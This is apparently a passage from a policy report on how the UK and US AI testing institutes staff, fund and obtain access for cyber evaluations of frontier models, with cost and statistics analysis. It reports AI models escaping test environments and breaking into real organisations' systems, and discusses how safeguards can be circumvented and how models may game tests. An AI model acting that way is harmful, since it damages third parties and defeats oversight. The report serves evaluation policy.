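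Temporary staff can fill some gaps. Some people join AISI on secondment, meaning on temporary loan from their usual employers. The British and American institutes agreed in September 2025 to exchange staff, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In the United States, other agencies can lend employees free of charge, and universities and other outside bodies can send people under a federal exchange scheme. IFP calls these arrangements piecemeal and doubts that they could sustain even a basic version of CAISI.

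Short appointments suit some kinds of testing better than others. A visiting expert can write hard biology questions or spend three months attacking a new model. Maintaining a test that triggers an obligation takes longer. Somebody has to know why each task is in the set, which prompts worked on earlier models, and whether a change in scores came from the model or from the test software. If that person leaves after a year, the next team has to reconstruct all this from the records while a developer with a permanent legal department disputes the result.

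Short tours can also create conflicts of interest. Someone who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it, and someone who has just left one may be too friendly or too hostile to it. Governments can manage this by keeping such people away from tests of their former and future employers. But if governments refuse to hire from developers, they lose most of the people who have worked with the strongest models. The Trump administration came close to refusing such a hire when it chose CAISI's director.

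### CAISI's changes of leadership

CAISI's troubles started before the fights over particular models. In 2025, its staff faced a threat of layoffs, and its new name that June came with a new focus on national security and foreign models. The next year was worse:

- **April 2026.** The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Chris Fall replaced him.
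- **May.** The Commerce Department took down part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.
- **July.** Fall resigned after three months. By the count in SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, he was the third testing chief to go in about a year. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director on top of his existing job.
- **October and November.** Reports emerged that senior staff would answer to the White House.

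Transformer and SAN both link Burns's removal to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and no report suggests that he was unfit for the job. The administration didn't disclose why Fall left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so his departure doesn't look like the removal of an outsider. In November the AP reported other departures from the center but didn't say how many.

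It is less clear how much this hurt the testing itself. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was continuing to test models and do research as it always had. Capable technical staff can run tests for a while without a permanent director, but someone senior has to negotiate access with developers, decide which dangers to prioritize and defend unwelcome results. Three months is too short for much of this, and an acting director who also runs NIST has limited time for it.

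The center also lost influence. Transformer's account of the Mythos and Fable affair suggests that CAISI tested the model a few days before the government took it offline, and that Fall was briefed on its abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the test results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July, the White House set up Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but left CAISI out.

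### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, CNA carried a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns was removed.

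The AP's account four weeks later was less definite, mentioning only the informal request to report to a White House office, which may be the same change. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics fear politicians could change or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these institutions. Others think the move could help, because a center close to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money.

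The hopeful reading has some support. CAISI was inside the Commerce Department when the administration ignored its work on Mythos and left it out of Gold Eagle, so distance from the White House did little to help it. If Kratsios and Cairncross now see its results before they decide what to do about a model, those results could matter more. Kratsios has also said publicly that CAISI needs more resources.

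But Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, and he would now be one of its managers. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a change because CAISI no longer publishes its results on American models. The risk is greatest near a threshold, where testers make many small judgments about which attempts to count and when to stop looking for a better prompt. A manager who wanted a particular answer could ask for another run, or ask to hold the report until after the model's release, without falsifying anything.

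If the threshold and method were fixed in advance, and somebody outside the chain of command could check a full record, such pressure would be visible whether CAISI answered to Commerce or to the White House. Without these safeguards, an official who can lose his job in four days would find it hard to report a result that the president's advisers don't want.

### AISI's reorganisation

AISI has had upheavals too. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to run AI policy in the science department, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in September 2025. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. In September its chief technology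 officer, Jade Leung, announced that she was stepping back at the end of the month for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November AISI had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, as shown in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The reorganisation worried people who wanted AISI to succeed. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that a new department takes 12 months to settle down, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The minister who answered Tarassenko confirmed the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public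 research funder, but Computer Weekly reports nothing about AISI's budget, only where the institute would go.

So far, the disruption looks milder than at CAISI. Ilott's promotion kept him in charge of the wider policy, and Leung stayed on as vice-chair. AISI was also still testing major models. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that AISI had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release (*PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). It's too early to know whether many of AISI's researchers will leave, since people usually take some months to find another job.

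Both countries have therefore moved their testers closer to the head of government. The British government still says publicly which models AISI has tested, whereas the public learned of the American review of Astra from OpenAI's chief executive. Britain's openness gives outsiders at least some chance of noticing if AISI's work changes after the move.

### Do AISI's larger resources show in its results?

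Transformer compared the credits in two system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

Other reports also show that AISI does a lot of work. Satariano and Mozur report that its staff have found serious weaknesses in every leading model they have tested, and that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from a recent version of ChatGPT despite its safeguards. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on cyber defence, and its findings inform regulators' work.

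The system cards are weaker evidence against CAISI than they appear, because developers write them and choose what to include. CAISI may have given its findings to other officials in confidence, or told a developer about a weakness that the developer then fixed without crediting anyone. Two cards are also a very small sample, and they come from a few months when the White House was restricting what CAISI could publish. Even if CAISI found nothing that the developers thought worth reporting, it might have spent its time measuring what the models could do.

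That last possibility matters most for triggers. The credited findings are mainly about safeguards. Testers got a model to do something its developer had tried to prevent, and one success is enough to prove such a weakness. A large and talented red team also helps with elicitation, but it can find dozens of weaknesses without producing a score precise enough to decide a model's legal status.

AISI's advantage in money and staff seems to produce more public findings, faster, but it doesn't guarantee that AISI can examine every model. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain had the best-funded body of its kind in the world. That may well be true, but without a legal right to the model, AISI could have had twice the budget and still been unable to test it.

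## What does a reliable test run cost in computing?

A cyber test good enough to trigger obligations would probably cost between $100,000 and $550,000 in computing for each model at 2026 prices. AISI could afford that for every major release, but CAISI for only a few models a year. The range is wide because the cost depends on how long testers let a model work on each task, how many times they repeat it and what the developer charges.

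### Why a score depends on the token budget

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. An agent in a cyber test uses tokens whenever it reads a tool's output, reasons about its next step or types a command. Testers set a token budget and stop the attempt when it runs out, because they could otherwise keep paying for a stuck model indefinitely.

Some of the attempts they stop would have succeeded later. To see how much this matters, testers can make long runs and note when each success came. The score at any smaller budget of t tokens is then

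S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts.

The score S(t) can't fall as the budget grows. If it is still rising when the testers stop, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Even if a model's score levels off as its token budget grows, that doesn't prove the model has reached its limit. The software around it may prevent it from using the extra tokens well, or the testers may have stopped too early to see any gain. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents and their costs, a larger budget seemed to add almost nothing to DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. But its runs had a low cap, so there was little high-budget work to examine.

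### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results, because models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from their mistakes. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that this was no longer true of the newest models. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, both organizations ran some of their own private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps.

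The recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

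In June, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work beyond cyber security. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five public benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one condition the software told the model whether its answer was right, and in the other it didn't. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its working memory filled up, a summary replaced the older text. The gains over the largest budgets that testers usually allow were very uneven:

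| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

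The medical result is the clearest exception. A computing budget 600 times larger added almost nothing, and all six models' scores levelled off within the usual limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July summary of this research, suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model answering a medical question can't check its answer in these ways.

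The same summary reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The gains in the table are small by comparison because the table starts from the largest budgets already in use, whereas AISI measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Most of the improvement on those benchmarks comes before 7 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's data from two cyber tests. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", a cyber range with a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. According to AISI, no model has finished this range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

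The US executive order covers these abilities, so the problem is worst where a government most wants a threshold. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, and a determined attacker with better software might get more from the same tokens. Defensive work may be different. On a benchmark of security investigations in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

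### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The two quantities followed a power law,

tokens ≈ c × (human time)^b,

where c is a constant and b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. When b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. When b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and in July AISI had yet to publish the full analysis.

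AISI illustrates the relationship by saying that a model needs thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Token use in these examples rises faster than the exponent allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even with b at 1, thousands of tokens would grow only to millions or tens of millions. Scaling up from the 30 million tokens for the 20-hour range gives 50 to 60 million for a 40-hour task. But on MirrorCode, in which the research organisation Epoch AI asks models to rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. The number of tokens needed for a week-long test is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

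### How the budget can decide a trigger

AISI's results on time horizons show how much the token budget could matter to a rule that relies on test results. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI reports that on its narrow cyber tasks, the horizon of the strongest models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress from one model to the next look faster.

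Suppose a law restricted any model with a horizon of 8 hours or more. The same models would be well below the threshold when tested with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million. If the horizon rose smoothly between the two measurements on a logarithmic scale, it would pass 8 hours at about 21 million tokens. A developer could avoid the restriction by persuading officials that 15 million was a reasonable token budget.

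The rule therefore has to fix the threshold, the budget and which tokens count toward it. An agent rereads its own history at every step, and testers can count this repeated text or leave it out. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents with budgets of 100 million tokens, notes that this choice moves the curve along the budget axis without changing its shape. In a legal rule, that shift could change which models are covered.

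The best basis for a test's token budget is probably what a plausible attacker could spend. AISI's published costs, discussed below, work out to about 85 cents per million tokens for two recent Anthropic models. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2 and 50 million about $43. Almost any criminal could afford the larger budget, so testing with only the smaller one would badly understate the danger. Any rule that sets the budget would need regular revision, because prices fall and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

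Small token budgets are still useful for comparing models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 tasks to include older results. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. However, a low budget can rank models correctly and still place all of them below a threshold they would pass with more tokens.

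### How many runs are enough?

Even with a large computing budget, a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. AISI usually makes ten runs on a cyber range. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. If a rule applied to models that succeed at least half the time, neither result would settle whether Mythos Preview was covered.

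A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For an observed success rate p in n runs, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Three successes in ten runs give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%, so both intervals include 50%. With ten runs, the whole interval falls on one side of 50% only if there are zero, one, nine or ten successes. The Chinese model Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, which gives an interval of 2% to 40%. Ten runs were therefore enough to place its success rate below 50% at that budget.

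Officials don't always need to be certain that a model is dangerous before restricting it. Under the first section's invented costs for a false alarm and a missed danger, they should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If the model succeeds in three of ten attempts and there is no earlier evidence about its success rate, the probability that its true rate is 50% or more is about 11%, so they should restrict it. One fewer success would reverse that decision.

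More runs would make such decisions less fragile. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points near 50%, testers need

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 96,

or about 100 runs. A margin of 5 points takes almost 400.

However, 100 runs on one range give a precise estimate only of how often a model can break into that network. Measuring that for other networks requires other ranges, which experts must build. Sets of narrow tasks have a milder version of the same problem. Five attempts at each of AISI's 96 tasks make 480 runs, but if a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the standard error is still about 5 percentage points, the same as with 96 runs.

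A 50% success threshold may also be wrong for attacks that can be cheaply retried. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds 30% of the time costs $283 per success, and one that succeeds 60% of the time costs $142. An attacker would hardly notice the difference. But the success rate of a single attempt still matters because a failed attempt on a real network can alert its defenders, whereas AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

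### What the runs cost

Published estimates of the cost of one run differ by a factor of more than 100. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley discusses an early estimate of $12,500 for a 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview. That estimate priced every token at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used the same method with lower prices and got $3,000 for GPT-5.5 and $5,000 for Mythos, using the price of Anthropic's Fable for the Mythos estimate.

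These figures are upper limits, as Crosley points out for the first one, because input costs less than output. Most of an agent's tokens are input, much of it text the agent rereads, and developers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. AISI's actual costs were much lower. A 100-million-token range run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. On narrow tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to almost $100 for a few hard ones.

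A rough cost estimate for a cyber test reliable enough to trigger obligations can start from AISI's 96 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and two ranges, with 100 runs each. The low estimate uses AISI's costs of $10 and $85 per run. The middle estimate multiplies those costs by five, since the newest models may be much more expensive. The upper bound assumes every run uses its whole budget and every token costs $50 per million. Testers also need runs to tune their prompts and tools, and a second team has to reproduce the result. If tuning takes three times as many runs as scoring, the total, including the second team's runs, is five times the cost of scoring once.

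| Part of the test | Low | Middle | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks, 480 runs | $4,800 | $24,000 | $1.2 million |
| Two ranges, 200 runs | $17,000 | $85,000 | $1.0 million |
| Scoring once | $21,800 | $109,000 | $2.2 million |
| With tuning and an independent repeat | $109,000 | $545,000 | $11 million |

The true cost is probably much closer to the first two columns than to the ceiling, because AISI's reported costs already include any discounts for repeated text. The multiplier of five is a guess, and a team that reuses last month's prompts could spend less. These figures cover only cyber security, and they exclude the servers for the simulated networks and the staff who read the logs.

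Staff probably cost more than the tokens do. The middle bill equals the cost of about one and a half technical employees, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year each. Making fewer runs would save a government little if its experts were left arguing over an unclear result.

### Two ways to economise

AISI is trying to use fewer and shorter runs. To shorten them, it wants to find "minimum informative budgets", the token budgets beyond which a model stops solving new tasks and further tokens would be wasted.

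It is hard to tell when a curve of score against tokens has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the score rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts each, one extra success during that doubling equals a rise of 0.9 points per tenfold increase, and two equal 1.9. A single lucky run could therefore change whether growth counts as weak. The researchers used this cut-off only to describe their curves, and a legal rule would need a more reliable one.

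Testers also have to do long runs to find out where shorter ones would have been enough. Every model was still improving on those tasks at 50 million tokens, so AISI has not yet found the smallest budget that is informative for them. A budget that was enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off before most of the newer ones. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from runs with smaller budgets, but lists this as an open question.

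Evaluators could also stop increasing the budget when Irregular's measure, cost per success, reaches its lowest point. The cost tends to fall as larger budgets produce more successes, then rise as attempts that are unlikely to succeed use more tokens. At the lowest point, an attacker gets the most successes for the money. But the success rate can keep rising after that, and a hostile state may not care about efficiency.

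AISI released optstop, a free tool that reduces the number of test runs. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops repeating tasks when the range of likely success rates is narrow enough, or when further runs have stopped narrowing it. It requires more evidence when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a danger test may be meant to detect even one rare success.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings with about 200 questions and ten repeats of each. It would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average. But these were short public tests of writing, mathematics and general knowledge, run on older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A test in which agents attack a network for 100 million tokens is a much harder case.

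The savings would probably be smaller for a test of whether a model finishes a range half the time. Pilditch found that savings were generally smaller with pass-or-fail scores than with graded ones, and smaller with scores near the middle of the scale than with very high or low ones. This test has both disadvantages. Designs with fewer repeats also leave less to cut, and AISI makes only five attempts at a narrow task. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, which a developer's lawyers would surely raise.

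The tool's second rule is also a poor fit for triggers. It can stop a test because the estimate has settled, even if the range of uncertainty still includes the threshold. Officials need to know which side of the threshold a model is on, and a stopping rule can be designed to determine that. Pilditch notes that statisticians have had such rules for choosing between two hypotheses since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

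For example, testers could stop as soon as the numbers of successes and failures differ by eight. A model with a true success rate of 90% would need about 10 runs on average. At 60%, the test would take about 37 runs on average and give the wrong answer about 4% of the time. At exactly 50%, it would take about 64 runs on average, and no number of runs could make the answer meaningful. This approach would take far fewer runs than testing every model 100 times, provided that the rule was in place before testing began.

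Neither way of saving compute reduces the run length a task requires. If a model needs 30 million tokens to finish an attack, a test that limits each run to 20 million will miss that ability, however many times the testers repeat it.

### The computing that AISI and CAISI can use

AISI has priority on public machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,444 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). The machine is very useful for research and for testing open-weight models, but it can't run Mythos or GPT-6 Astra unless their developers hand over the weights, which they normally keep on their own servers. AISI needs tokens from the developers to test those models, so its priority on public machines doesn't reduce the cost of testing them.

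AISI could pay for this computing from its ordinary budget of $88 million. Testing ten models a year would cost about $1.1 million on the low estimate and $5.5 million on the middle one, or between 1% and 6% of that budget. Even if biology and chemistry tests doubled the total, computing would remain a modest expense.

CAISI has fewer resources, and it doesn't appear to have published an inventory of its computing. Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in early 2026 CAISI was looking for outside companies to host and run open-weight models. It wanted suppliers that could quickly set up new models and expand capacity, and that wouldn't keep the data. NIST hoped to award a contract by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

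In their July assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the score is more uncertain than those of the other models.

IFP's cost model allows 8% for computing, which would give CAISI about $1 million a year with the federal technology loan and $680,000 without it. These are estimates because CAISI's spending on computing isn't public. The smaller amount would pay for about six cyber tests a year on the low estimate of their cost, or one on the middle estimate. The $27 million that the White House requested for fiscal 2027 would raise the computing allowance to about $1.8 million, enough for 16 tests a year on the low estimate or three on the middle one.

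Longer tests would be harder for CAISI to afford. If the range runs used a billion tokens each, as the largest MirrorCode run did, they would cost ten times as much. Including tuning and an independent repeat, they would cost $850,000 per model at AISI's reported prices and more than $4 million at five times those prices.

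## How much depends on developers and contractors?

A government can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer lets its evaluators use it. American and British evaluators rely on voluntary agreements for access, though the EU's AI Office can demand it by law. In the summer and autumn of 2026, a developer's safety halt and a request from the White House each kept some outside testers from using new models. Contractors build some of the tests, but a government can replace a contractor, while only the developer can supply its unreleased model.

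### What evaluators need from a developer

Developers normally keep their strongest models on servers they control. Evaluators send tasks over the internet and receive the model's output. So even a developer that agrees to a test decides which version the evaluators get, how fast they can query it and how much of its working they see.

| What the developer provides | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
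| The model before release | The result comes too late to inform the release |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Testers can't bring out the model's full ability |
| Enough queries | The score is imprecise near the threshold, and long attempts end early |
| Reasoning traces | Testers struggle to tell whether a model failed, refused or gamed the test |
| Several weeks | Testers fall back on quick automated tests, which may miss the danger that the rule is about |
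| The same version later on | Another team can't repeat the test |
| A promise not to study the questions | The questions may stop being secret |

Safeguards can hide a large part of what a model can do. Anthropic's public models run with classifiers, programs that read all inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests, such as requests to write malware. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but a classifier blocks a third of its attempts. The model scores 40%, below a 50% threshold, but a criminal who gets around the classifier can use it to complete the full 60% of tasks.

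A model tested with "reduced safeguards" may or may not still have its safety training. In the cyber tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which have neither. A model with safety training may decline a task it could do, so a helpful-only version gives a better measure of ability. Officials comparing a score with a threshold need to know which version produced it.

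The number of queries matters because reliable cyber tests use so much text. The test priced in the previous section has 480 runs on narrow tasks and 200 on cyber ranges. If every run used its whole token budget, scoring the model once would take 44 billion tokens, and tuning and an independent repeat would bring the total to 220 billion. If the developer let testers use 1 million tokens a minute, scoring once would take a month and the whole programme five months. At 10 million tokens a minute, these times would fall to three days and 15 days. Many runs would finish early, so these times are upper limits, but a developer could still make a 30-day test impossible by setting a low rate.

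A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Anthropic's investigators could tell from these traces that one of its models, Opus 4.7, had recognized that it was attacking a real company. They would have had to guess this if they had seen only the model's commands. Traces are still incomplete evidence, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its behaviour.

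Testers may also see a different version of a model from the one customers get. For example, AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 2025. If a developer keeps training a model after the test, the official score is for a different version from the one it sells. If the developer deletes the snapshot, nobody can check the score in a later dispute.

Evaluators also risk exposing private questions each time they send them to a model on a developer's servers, because the developer could in principle store and read them. A developer would have a reason to do so if the results could trigger burdensome obligations, and evaluators mostly have to trust that it won't.

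### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these memoranda of understanding covered research, testing and evaluation, and gave the institute a framework for getting major new models before and after release.

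On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some of the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified environments. NIST also wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this describes their usual practice and doesn't show that they must do so for every model.

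NIST's announcement left out most of the details that would matter for a trigger, including the number of days or queries, whether CAISI sees reasoning traces, what happens if a developer refuses, and who decides whether CAISI may publish a result.

The separate announcement that the Commerce Department took down in May had been online for at most six days, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). The link later led to CAISI's site, where TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found only general information about the programme. The removal made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised, although removing a web page doesn't end an agreement.

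Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the arrangement as covering all five major frontier developers. That count leaves out Meta, which was not part of the announcement, according to TNW. Tom's Hardware also said that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. According to Transformer, nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A company can ignore a result it dislikes and apparently can also stop sending models.

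### The British agreements

AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. In October 2025, a member of Parliament asked the science department about making pre-release tests compulsory. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied that AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to mandate requirements for developers.

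AISI has partnerships with most of the companies that work with CAISI. It has described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing and voluntary. In December 2025, it expanded its research with Google DeepMind under a new memorandum. On May 5, 2026, the day CAISI announced its new agreements, AISI announced an agreement with Microsoft. It covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

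The public can't easily tell how much access these partnerships bring. In January 2026, Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. He answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June, the government was more forthcoming. A minister said in a House of Lords debate that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

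### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

AISI had good relations with Anthropic, but the Financial Times reported that the company withheld the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Similar American organisations did get to test the model, which went to approved partners on September 1. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

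Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before its partners got the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the White House request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

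The administration then changed its mind. On October 11, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

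AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and mentioned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a reasonable answer from a research institute. Mythos 5.1 updates a model family that AISI already knew, and AISI can learn a lot about what the strongest systems can do by testing Astra.

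If a British obligation depended on the test, AISI would need to test Mythos 5.1, because the obligation would apply to that model and officials couldn't work out its score from Astra's. Without testing it, AISI also couldn't know whether 5.1 was a small update or a large jump.

Britain therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developers. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, but that evidently didn't prevent the White House request. The problem is smaller for an American obligation that depends on the tests, because the White House wanted its own agencies to see the models first. The request is also understandable, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is risky to share before anyone has fixed them. But a request like this can arrive without warning and last as long as the administration likes.

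### Anthropic's halt to cyber tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cyber tests, and it halted all of those tests the same day after finding signs that Claude models had reached the internet.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The runs took place in, or in contact with, a test environment supplied by Irregular, the security company that had studied token budgets with AISI. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

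External tests stayed on hold longer than Anthropic's own. The company had resumed both by August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but it gave no exact date. The halt to external tests could therefore have lasted up to 39 days, longer than the access period in the US executive order. August was probably also when outside cyber testers would most have wanted to work on Mythos 5.1, since it went to its first users on September 1.

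The halt was sensible, because more testing could have harmed more companies. But Anthropic alone decided when to stop and when to restart. If an agency had faced a legal deadline during the halt, it would have had to decide without a cyber score or let the deadline pass.

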